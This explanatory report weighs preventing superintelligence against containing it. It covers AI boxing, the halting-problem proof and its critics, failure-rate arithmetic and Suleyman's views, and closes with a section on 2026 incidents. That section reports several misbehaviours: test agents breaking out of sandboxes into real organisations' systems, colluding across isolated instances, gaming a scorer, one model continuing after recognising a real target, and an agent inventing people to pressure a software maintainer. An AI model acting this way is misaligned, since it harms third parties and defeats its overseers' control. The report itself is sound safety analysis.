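# Preventing superintelligence or containing it: which is the more tractable safety strategy?

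## What does it mean to prevent superintelligence, or to contain it?

A superintelligence is an AI system substantially more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, but several large companies are trying to build one. Many AI researchers worry that nobody could control it, and the worst outcome they discuss is human extinction.

Prevention and containment are two responses to that worry. Prevention means keeping anyone from building a superintelligence, either temporarily or permanently. Containment means limiting what an existing superintelligence can reach or affect, whatever its goals. The two often compete in policy debates, but some of the people who trust containment least still want its tools (barriers, monitors, limits on access) because they think those tools could help stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

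### The vocabulary

Definitions of superintelligence differ slightly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as a system vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, while *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) requires substantial superiority at all of them. Both definitions require breadth, which matters more than the difference between them. A chess program that beats every living player is not a superintelligence, because it can do nothing else. A superintelligence would outdo the best chip designers, the best lawyers and the security engineers guarding it. The more familiar term artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to a less capable system, one that matches people across cognitive tasks without surpassing them.

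Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes as sets of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network scores well on its tasks. Inference is running the finished model. For example, a company might spend months training a chatbot in a data centre, and inference happens when a customer asks the chatbot to shorten a letter. Both use computing power, or "compute". Engineers measure the compute of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

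Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so a single chip would have needed more than a century. Developers therefore run thousands of chips together, and the physical bulk of that hardware is a large part of why people think governments could police AI development.

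Alignment is the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers, or humanity, intend. For example, a factory owner might give an AI agent the job of cutting costs. If the agent leaves the safety inspections alone because its goals include the workers' safety, alignment has worked. If it would have cancelled the inspections but has no access to the schedule, containment has worked. Prevention would mean that nobody had built an agent this capable.

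Prevention can be temporary. It is often a moratorium, an agreed or legally required halt to a class of AI development, usually until developers meet stated conditions. Scher and colleagues recount that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 asking for such a conditional prohibition.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) distinguishes four ways things could go well: scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful; humanity bans the research; the powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity; or people can reliably detect and disable the systems with destructive goals. Banning the research is prevention. Containment is closest to detecting and disabling, although it can in principle restrain a system whose goals nobody has detected.

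### Two meanings of one word

The word "containment" is confusing because writers use it in two senses. Computer scientists mostly mean holding one system behind barriers. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, describes this as keeping a superintelligent agent in sealed hardware so that it can do no harm. The usual picture is a machine in a locked room with no network connection and a guard who reads its answers.

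Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later became head of Microsoft AI, gave "containment" a much wider meaning in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. In the passage that Rowe (2025) reprints in *FROM THE PAGE*, it means the ability to control, limit and, if necessary, close down technologies at any stage, which includes stopping a technology from spreading in the first place. Containment in this sense applies to a whole technology and everyone who might use it. Suleyman's example of success in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) was civil aviation, which he thinks an extremely strict licensing regime has made "unbelievably safe".

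This wider containment partly overlaps with prevention. A government that refuses every licence to build a superintelligence both prevents one and contains the technology in the sense of Suleyman's book. But aviation licensing contains aeroplanes without stopping people from building them.

So two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about containment, because one calls it hopeless, meaning confining a system, while the other calls it urgent, meaning licences and export controls. Even a single author may use the word in different senses. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) explains "contain" as "secure and control" and sets it beside "align", so he now means controlling a particular system. Aguirre believes a superintelligence would be inherently uncontrollable, but writes of "longer-term containment of AI power" when discussing international agreements.

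From here on, this report uses "containment" only in the narrow sense of limits on an existing system. A "containment measure" is any barrier, monitor or access limit of the kind containment relies on, even when someone applies it to chips, a laboratory or a weaker AI system. Under these definitions, someone can consistently think that containment would fail and that containment measures might help with prevention.

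### Where the question came from

In 1951, Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, though he thought humanity would feel greatly humbled even so (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He does not seem to have relied on this method, because in another text from the same year, listed in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he expected the machines to take control at some stage.

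The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, took the idea further. Good (1962) wrote that there should sooner or later be only one very powerful "oracle" machine, under United Nations control, because several machines might come into conflict. The proposal covers who would control the machine but not how they would confine it, so it is closer to Suleyman's wide sense of containment than to keeping a machine in a locked room.

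In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

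People who quote the passage often drop that proviso, as a Gizmodo article points out. They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good declared that human survival depended on building such a machine early. So Good, whose remark about control became a classic, did not advocate prevention. His remedy also looks circular, because a machine that willingly teaches its makers how to control it already has goals that are close to right.

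Later proposals for "boxed" AI tried to avoid relying on the system's docility by sealing it in and leaving only a narrow channel for questions and answers. The best-known test of the idea, the AI-box experiment, was a role-play between two people, with no AI involved. In the experiment, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began in the early 2000s, one person played a superintelligence and tried, through typed conversation alone, to persuade the other, who played its gatekeeper, to release it. The person playing the AI often won, and the essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* suggests that these results may have helped turn the young AI safety community away from containment and towards alignment. Role-play between two people is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do or what a trained team of guards could withstand.

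The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its standard division in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Capability control limits what a system can do; motivation selection shapes what it wants. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, tabulate his methods. Capability control includes:

- boxing, which isolates the system physically or informationally;
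- incentives, which make it dependent on rewards that humans control;
- stunting, which means running it on inferior hardware or inferior data;
- tripwires, which shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous.

Motivation selection ranges from programming ethical principles directly to giving the system a procedure for choosing better moral rules than its makers'. Containment as defined above covers boxing, tripwires and most of stunting. Incentives fit that definition poorly because they work only if the system's goals lead it to seek the reward.

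In Bostrom's view, according to John Danaher's summary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, developers would have to put either kind of method in place before an AI reached superintelligence. After that, the AI could have a decisive strategic advantage over humans and might be impossible to constrain.

*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group post on the book, says that boxing, stunting and tripwires mostly seem to stall a system, and that while one careful developer keeps its AI in a box, a careless competitor can build another and leave it free. The post compares capability control to slowing down AI research, which helps for a while as people look for a better solution. It also allows that containment might do more than delay the problem if the controlled system did enough useful work to bring about a more stable situation.

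### The argument

In his 2021 paper *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Alexey Turchin concluded that measures for containing AI will work only if people use them to keep a superintelligence from being created. He gathered more than 50 ideas for confining an AI and judged that together they could give a relatively high probability of holding a human-level system, but might not hold a superintelligence.

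1. A superintelligence would defeat any containment.
2. A defeat could not be undone.
3. People can still control the inputs that building a superintelligence requires.
4. Therefore containment measures are useful only for stopping its creation.

There are both informal and formal arguments that no barrier would hold. Aguirre doubts that people could control something they can neither understand nor predict. Alfonseca and colleagues offer a proof from computability theory, which CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* disputes. Others think the claim is too hasty. The science writer Brian Clegg, quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. *Could a superintelligence be contained once it exists?* examines the claim, and the containment failures of 2026 provide evidence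 from weaker systems.

The argument depends more on irreversibility than it first appears to. Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and regulators could change the rules before the next one. Containment could improve in the same way if people could switch off a superintelligence that had escaped and repair the damage. But Scher and colleagues argue that the far harder alignment problems are likely to appear only at capability levels where humanity could not recover from failure. The same two questions bear on this premise, since the aftermath of a small failure gives some idea of what recovery takes.

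On control of the inputs, Scher and colleagues point out that frontier AI development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and Aguirre notes that only a handful of companies make them. The premise includes the word "still" because hardware may spread and supply-chain bottlenecks may loosen. Scher and colleagues consider both more likely the longer an agreement takes. Testing the premise means asking how limits on compute would work and whether anyone could verify them, how long they would hold, and whether rival states and companies would agree to stop.

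Each premise supports a different part of the conclusion. If some barrier could hold a superintelligence, or people could recover from a breach, the word "only" would be wrong, because containment would still have a use after the system existed. If nobody can control the inputs, the word "useful" might be wrong. The argument also assumes, without stating it, that a superintelligence would need containing. An aligned one might not, so the argument should not persuade a reader who expects alignment to succeed in time.

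Turchin has become less hopeful about his own measures. Commenting on the post *Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy?*, he wrote that most of his ideas would probably not work now that many copies of chatbots run at once and anyone can download open-weight models. He made the remark in passing and gave no analysis, but if he is right, the problem extends to prevention, because measures that cannot contain today's systems would also be poor tools for preventing superintelligence. *Can containment measures stop a superintelligence from being built?* tests this conclusion, and *Is the choice only between preventing and containing?* covers the options the argument omits.

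### What "tractable" means

A strategy may be sound in principle but unachievable in practice. We judge how tractable each strategy is by five criteria: whether it is technically possible, whether it is politically achievable, its cost, how much failure it can tolerate, and how long it must hold.

A strategy is technically possible if the tools it needs exist or could exist. Containment needs a barrier that a superintelligence could not pass, and prevention needs a reliable way to find a forbidden training run in a hidden data centre. Political attainability depends on whether the people who would have to act will do so, which is a problem for both strategies. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty to prevent superintelligence does not exist today. Suleyman observes that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to work constantly at containment and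 alignment, so a technique that succeeds inside one careful company would not be enough.

Both strategies also have drawbacks. Scher and colleagues write that their prevention plan would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, add some risk of authoritarian abuse, and give up the American lead. Containment makes an AI less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if a control strategy blocks its harmful actions and allows the rest. This rules out cutting off all communication with the machine by sealing it in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks electromagnetic signals.

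A strategy tolerates failure if people would notice a breach and could repair it. A secret training run would breach a moratorium, but inspectors could still find it before the forbidden system exists. A breach of containment would release a superintelligence that already exists. Prevention therefore starts with an advantage in tolerating failure, provided that the inspectors are competent.

The longer a strategy has to work, the more likely it is to fail at some point. If a strategy has a 1% chance of failing each year, independently of other years, it has about a 90% chance of lasting ten years and about a 60% chance of lasting fifty. Suleyman thinks people would have to contain and align a self-improving superintelligence "constantly, in perpetuity", and over an unlimited period even a tiny constant risk makes eventual failure almost certain. The risk of failure also accumulates during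 a moratorium, but a moratorium might be able to end. Scher and colleagues would keep theirs, perhaps for decades, until developers could build a superintelligence safely. If that never became possible, the moratorium would have to be permanent too.

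## Could a superintelligence be contained once it exists?

The practical arguments against containing a superintelligence are stronger than the mathematical ones, which get more attention because a proof sounds final.

### A useful box has an opening

Suppose a company keeps a superintelligence on a sealed computer and wants it to design a cancer drug. Letting no information out would keep the company safe, but the company would never get the design. If the design is released, chemists will make the molecule and doctors will give it to patients, so the system will have affected the world through them. Any useful output gives the system a channel of influence in this way, and Alfonseca and colleagues report Bostrom's view that even a minimal channel makes it impossible to fully guarantee safety.

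How safely people can use a contained superintelligence's output depends on how well they can check it. A mathematical proof is easy to check because a simple program can go through it line by line, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it. A cancer drug is harder, because trials would show whether it shrinks tumours but might miss an effect that takes ten years to appear. Advice on running an economy is harder still, since the only real test is to follow it. An owner who accepted only checkable answers would be much safer, but would give up much of the potential benefit of a superintelligence.

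The owner could also restrict what the AI can say. In 2012 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed letting a confined AI answer only yes or no, which leaves little room for persuasion. Each answer carries only one bit of information, but 20 answers together can pick out one possibility from about a million. Even one answer can do harm if the question is important enough. A false "yes" to the question of whether a vaccine is safe would do so.

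A different design has the AI choose each answer as if nobody would read it. Such a system would have no reason to slant its answers to influence the reader. However, this restricts the system's goals rather than its access to the outside world. Its developers would have to get its goals right in at least this one respect, which is a small version of the alignment problem that containment was supposed to avoid.

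### Guards and designers

The people who read the system's answers are another weakness. Trained staff might do better than the gatekeepers in the AI-box role-plays. Defenders of containment sensibly suggest teaching guards to recognise persuasion, rotating them in short shifts, screening out people who are easy to manipulate, and letting only staff who cannot release the system talk to it. Banks similarly make sure that no single clerk can open the vault.

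These precautions would make it harder for a superintelligence to persuade a guard to release it, but they would protect less against an answer that people accept because it looks useful. Someone with authority has to read the drug design and decide whether to make the drug. If the company took away that person's power to act, the answer would be pointless.

The owners might also open the box without the system persuading them to. If a company's rival connects its own system to the internet and earns ten times as much, the company will be under pressure to do the same. Much of the early literature on confinement is about whether a box could hold, and it covers little about whether the owners would want to keep it shut.

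Containment could also fail because of an attack that nobody has thought of. A security team can block every route of attack it knows of, but a superintelligence would be better at security engineering and might find one the team missed. People often compare this to playing chess against a far stronger opponent, where you should expect to lose even though you can't predict which move will beat you.

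Defenders of containment reply that, unlike chess players, the people containing a superintelligence can choose the starting conditions. A competent amateur with a king and three rooks will beat a world champion who has only a king. This is a good reply, because intelligence cannot overcome every constraint, and even a superintelligence could not escape a system that really had no way out.

Chess has a few rules that both players know, but nobody knows all the rules that govern a data centre, with its millions of lines of software, its chips from many suppliers and its maintenance contractors. The people containing a superintelligence may believe they have a large advantage and be wrong about how their own safeguards work. They could build a system with no way out, but they would find it very hard to know that they had.

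### Many boxes, many years

Containment has to work at every site that holds a superintelligence, for as long as the system there exists. Suleyman says that counting labs, start-ups and governments still leaves out "the bad actors and the crazy garage tinkerers".

Small risks add up quickly across systems and years. If 20 superintelligences exist for 20 years, and each has the same independent chance *p* of breaking out in any given year, the chance of at least one breach over those 400 system-years is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰. That is about 98% if *p* is 1%, and about 33% if *p* is 0.1%.

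| Yearly chance of a breach, per system | One system, 2 years | One system, 20 years | 20 systems, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 18% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% | 33% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 4% |

To keep the total risk of a containment failure at 1% for 20 systems over 20 years, each system's containment would need a yearly failure rate of about 1 in 40,000. Nobody knows what the real rate would be, because nobody has ever confined a superintelligence.

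It also depends on three assumptions, the first of which is that the boxes fail independently. If all 20 sites copied the same design, one flaw might open every box or none of them. If the boxes only ever failed together, they would behave like a single box and the 98% would fall to 18%, although a failure would then release 20 systems at once. Uncertainty about the barriers lowers the figure too. Someone who thinks *p* is equally likely to be zero or 2% has an average estimate of 1%, but should put the chance of a breach at about 50%.

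The calculation also assumes a constant rate. The rate might fall as guards get better with practice, or rise as the systems get more capable. If the yearly rate began at 0.1% and doubled every five years, the chance of a breach over the 20 years would be about 78% instead of 33%.

Finally, the figures are as serious as they look only if one breach is fatal. If people could recover from nine breaches out of ten, a 1% yearly chance of a breach would mean a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster, and the total would drop from 98% to 33%. That would reduce the risk as much as making every barrier ten times better. The argument therefore depends heavily on its second premise, that a defeat could not be undone.

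### The halting problem

Alfonseca and colleagues try to settle the question of containment with a mathematical proof, released as a preprint in 2016 and published in a journal in 2021. They argue that no program can correctly determine, for every AI system, whether running it would harm people. The proof relies on a famous result that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

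A program that counts down from ten to zero obviously stops, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number with no instruction to finish obviously runs forever. For many other programs, it is hard to tell whether they will stop. One example is a program that checks each even number above 2 in turn and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether such a number exists. Running the program does not settle the question, because a program still running after a year might stop tomorrow.

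The halting problem is to find a method that correctly predicts, in finite time, whether any given program will stop on any given input. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that there is no such method.

Suppose somebody had written a perfect predictor of whether any program will stop on a given input. A programmer could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses the predictor to determine whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the prediction is "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if the prediction is "runs forever", Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, the prediction is false either way, so the predictor was not perfect.

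This does not mean that every program is unpredictable. The countdown still stops. It means that no single method gets every program right.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program, *R*, that takes in data, *D*, about the state of the world and acts on the world according to its output. A controller that blocks only harmful actions needs a checker, which they call Harm, that always finishes and gives the right answer. The checker also has to work in isolation, so that checking a dangerous program doesn't hurt people.

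"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" assumes, for the sake of argument, that someone could define harm precisely in a programming language. That assumption is generous, and the paper itself ends with the fable of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Harm exists and is right about every program and every input.
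2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* ever finishes, carries out an action that harms people.
3. *T* cannot hurt anybody while it runs, because it has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if *T* stops, and only if *T* stops.
4. Run Harm on HaltHarm. The answer "harmful" means that *T* stops, and "harmless" means that *T* runs forever.
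5. Harm would thus solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*, which is impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

If *T* searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, for example, a perfect safety checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, an old unsolved problem in number theory, before it could determine whether HaltHarm was safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the proof from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine can simulate any other program, that its input can be anything such a program could receive, and that at least one of its available operations harms people. Under these assumptions, checking a superintelligence is as hard as checking all programs, and they conclude that no single algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem.

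### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University accepts the mathematics, which it traces back to Henry Gordon Rice's work in 1953, but rejects the conclusion many readers drew. The theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about a particular program. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no general procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, and specialists in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, have shown that a whole operating system does what its designers intended.

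In CSER's view, the assumption about simulating other programs does not support the argument, because developers could build an AI that never runs arbitrary programs. Even the ability to run any program need not make an AI unpredictable in principle. A person with a pencil and enough paper could work through any program by hand, and this does not make people unpredictable in principle.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They point out that formal verification works for very restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. But people want a superintelligence for problems like epidemics and climate change, where the input is the state of the world.

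CSER is right that the theorem does not make a safe superintelligence impossible, but Alfonseca and colleagues are right that nobody can currently verify that one is safe. The weights of today's leading systems emerged from training, and no engineer wrote them to be provably safe. A superintelligence built to be checkable is, for now, a hope. CSER itself warns that complex programs can have consequences that nobody predicts in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

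A puzzle in the paper shows that a problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases, though with difficulty. Among very simple computing machines with a given number of internal states, a "busy beaver" is the one that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers. When the journal version appeared, mathematicians knew the answer only for machines with fewer than five states. The best five-state machine anyone had found ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others remained unresolved. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024, after decades of work on a machine far simpler than a pocket calculator. The effort needed grows without limit as the number of states rises. Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that checking a superintelligence for harm would be harder.

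A gap that matters more for containment is that the proof's definition requires the controller to allow everything harmless as well as block everything harmful. A more cautious checker could spend an hour looking for a proof that a program is safe, approve the program if it finds one, and block it otherwise. This checker would always finish and never approve a harmful program, but it would also block many harmless ones. The theorem does not rule it out, but it might approve hardly anything its owners want, which brings back the dilemma about useful outputs.

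The proof is also about inspecting the superintelligence, but people could inspect its container instead. A gate that lets through only "yes" or "no" is a small program that people can write themselves, and CSER says engineers can verify programs of this kind. Verification could show that the gate's code lets only one bit through at a time, but not that acting on that bit would be safe.

In the abstract of their 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues called containment impossible in principle, but in the 2021 journal version they narrowed the claim to "total containment". They also allowed in the later version that approximate methods might, at best, make the error rate arbitrarily small but not zero. That would be enough in practice, since a failure rate of 1 in 40,000 per system per year would keep the risk from 20 systems over 20 years at about 1%. However, an average error rate across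 programs means little if the program being inspected can seek out the cases that the checker gets wrong.

Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar point with smartphones. Nobody can prove that opening an app will not set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear war, yet people open apps all day without worrying. They write that it is not obvious whether people could be as relaxed about a superintelligence. Unlike an ordinary app, a superintelligence might be looking for the flaw that its testers missed. But this repeats the practical argument about unforeseen attacks, and the theorem adds very little to it. The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. There is strong reason to expect containment to fail eventually, but no proof that it must.

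### Recognising a superintelligence

The paper's second result gets less attention but is just as relevant to prevention. Rice's theorem extends the halting result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, and superintelligence is such a property. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people might not know when a superintelligent machine had arrived.

Undecidability is also a problem for anyone who uses the paper to argue for a ban. A law against building a superintelligence needs some way to tell whether a given system is one, and no general test can do that for every program. If undecidability ruled out containment, it would also rule out a ban that depended on the same sort of perfect test.

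In practice, this problem rules out neither prevention nor containment, because inspectors and engineers deal with particular systems and can accept some error. A ban can also avoid the question of whether a system is superintelligent by regulating something measurable, such as the amount of compute in a training run. Such a proxy will catch some harmless systems and may miss a dangerous one that needed unusually little compute. People trying to contain a system can use proxies too, for instance by treating every system above a certain size as if it were superintelligent.

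Both strategies still face the practical difficulty of recognizing superintelligence. A laboratory that plans to move its AI into stricter containment once it becomes superintelligent has to notice when that happens, and a government that plans to stop development just short of superintelligence has to know where the threshold is.

### Buying time

Defenders of containment make a better case when they argue only that a barrier can be useful without being perfect. A box that holds for two years gives people two years to work on alignment. Imperfect alignment may not help in the same way, because an AI whose goals are almost right may be as dangerous as one whose goals are badly wrong. In an example that Alfonseca and colleagues take from Bostrom, a superintelligence told to maximise happiness might follow its instructions faithfully by destroying all life on Earth and running fast computer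 simulations of happy thoughts.

The contrast is slightly oversimplified. A box with one remaining flaw may offer no protection against a system that finds the flaw on the first day. Some kinds of partial alignment would also be very valuable, such as an AI that has several wrong goals but reliably lets people correct it. Still, the arithmetic supports using containment as a temporary measure. At a 1% yearly failure rate, containing 20 systems for 20 years will almost certainly lead to a breach, while containing one system for two years carries about a 2% chance of one. Even at a 10% yearly failure rate, a single box has about an 81% chance of lasting two years.

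So a lone, careful developer with a plan for the time gained could get real value from a box, provided that the superintelligence did not defeat it at once. The first premise, in its strong form, denies exactly that. The developer would also need competitors to hold off for those two years. And confidence in the box might lead the developer to build a system that it would otherwise have left alone, a worry that belongs with the question of *Can containment measures stop a superintelligence from being built?*

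The most developed proposal for making a confined system useful is the "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined several ways to control an oracle. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous, and that even this narrow approach raises considerable difficulties.

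Optimists about oracles expect them to be useful even if their goals are wrong. They think an oracle could help with materials science, medicine and mathematics, and would have a reason to cooperate because its owners would soon modify or replace a system that gave bad answers. That incentive may be real, but it makes good behaviour hard to interpret, because an oracle with the wrong goals could also give good answers while it waited for its owners to trust it.

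Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether even a perfect box would let experts test an AI until they are satisfied that they can release it, as many people imagine. They quote Yampolskiy's 2012 answer that nobody should ever let an AI out, whatever the circumstances. If he is right, a measure meant to be temporary has to last forever. Containment could end only if somebody verified the AI's goals or behaviour, which depends on progress on alignment.

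Yampolskiy has since become more pessimistic. In his early work, he looked for better ways to confine an AI, but in his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, he argued that people cannot fully control a superintelligence because they could not adequately explain, predict or verify what it does. Like the halting proof, the impossibility results behind this view rule out only guarantees, and a control method can work without one.

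His argument is stronger when he puts the burden of proof on the developers. Nobody has shown that controlling a superintelligence is possible, and if a failure would be permanent, it seems reasonable to ask for strong evidence before building one. But this is a reason not to build a superintelligence under uncertainty, and someone who accepts it can still think that containment might well work.

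### Containment first

Suleyman, the most prominent advocate of containment in the industry, thinks AI companies have their priorities in the wrong order. "You can't steer something you can't control", he wrote on X in January 2026, in a post that NDTV Profit quoted in *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*. He explained there that containment means setting enforceable limits on what a system can do, and that alignment without such limits amounts to "asking nicely".

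It makes sense to limit which tools an AI can use, because the limit works whatever the AI's goals are and so protects people from alignment mistakes they have not noticed. Alignment researchers also need a system to stay contained while they study and correct it.

Suleyman argues for "containment first", but he is not confident that a box would hold a superintelligence. In his 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, under the heading "Containment is necessary", he wrote that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met had a reassuring answer to how people could guarantee safety. He has called a self-improving, autonomous superintelligence an "anti-goal" and said that it "would be very hard to contain", according to The Hans India's *Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman Warns AI Superintelligence Could Slip Beyond Human Control*.

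Suleyman's alternative, which he calls humanist superintelligence, is a set of systems that each excel in one domain and have little autonomy. The essay's main example is a medical system that diagnosed 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for human doctors. He expects such systems to be easier to contain, which is plausible because a diagnostic program needs access to little besides medical records. But like a chess program, they are too narrow to count as superintelligences in the sense used here, so containing them would not show that a superintelligence could be contained.

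In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which it describes as subordinate, aligned and contained. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, the models must not resist correction or shutdown, expand their goals or hide their reasoning from reviewers, and they must abandon a task rather than break a rule to finish it. Suleyman linked the need for such control to the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face.

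Much of Microsoft's draft code of conduct is a form of alignment, since the company will use it to train its models, as Suleyman told Reuters in an interview cited in The Indian Express's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. A model trained not to resist shutdown will obey only if the training has worked, so by Suleyman's own standard such a rule is closer to asking nicely than to an enforceable limit. Other parts of the code are nearer to containment or outside supervision. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman* lists independent checks, thresholds based on training compute, and a requirement that communication between models be understandable to people. The same article describes Suleyman's wider idea of containment as reducing a system's autonomy and deciding which tools it can use.

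Suleyman also worries that some training could undermine containment. He suspects that a model that has learned to think of itself as having rights may be harder to switch off when its actions conflict with what people want. He presents this as a hypothesis for experiments to test, and it remains unconfirmed.

Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us", and that containment and alignment were both prerequisites for releasing superintelligent tools, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. If nobody can meet those conditions and Microsoft keeps this promise, it would never finish a superintelligence, and its policy would amount to prevention. The policy would not bind other developers, and Suleyman's essay acknowledges that those building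 less safe systems may be able to move faster.

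## What do the containment failures of 2026 show?

In 2026, some of the best-equipped AI developers and testers failed to keep AI agents within the limits they had set, even though the agents were far weaker than a superintelligence. Several published detailed accounts. AI agents carry out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one. In most of the best-documented cases, the agents were taking hacking tests, which required them to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden data.

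### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also got into OpenAI's own research network and by 19 July had full administrator access to one of its computing clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

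Outside investigators checked part of this account during six days of work at OpenAI for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in these experiments never took part in the exchange. A few found the exchange but refused to help, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

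The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack served mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The attack did not improve the agents' scores.

OpenAI's test environments did not fail independently in this attack, whereas the earlier calculation about 20 superintelligences in 20 boxes assumed that each box would. Once a few agents had found a way to communicate, they passed on what they had learned, which hundreds of others could then use. More boxes of the same kind would have added more agents to the attack.

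### Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching its own records. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 real computers.

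Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that supplied the test environment, and they mostly treated the real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits the models that believed they were in a simulation, but it fits Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, less well, because it recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on.

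The third case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven different models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

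In the AISI case, nothing escaped in the strict sense, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. It did both to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI adds in a separate account that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. The case is therefore better evidence of how agents behave without a barrier than of how well barriers work.

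### After the repairs

On 18 August OpenAI announced stronger security and monitoring for its test environments. On 20 September an agent in a training run sent questions to a public chatbot, although it should have had no access to the live internet. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first such failure OpenAI had reported since the August improvements.

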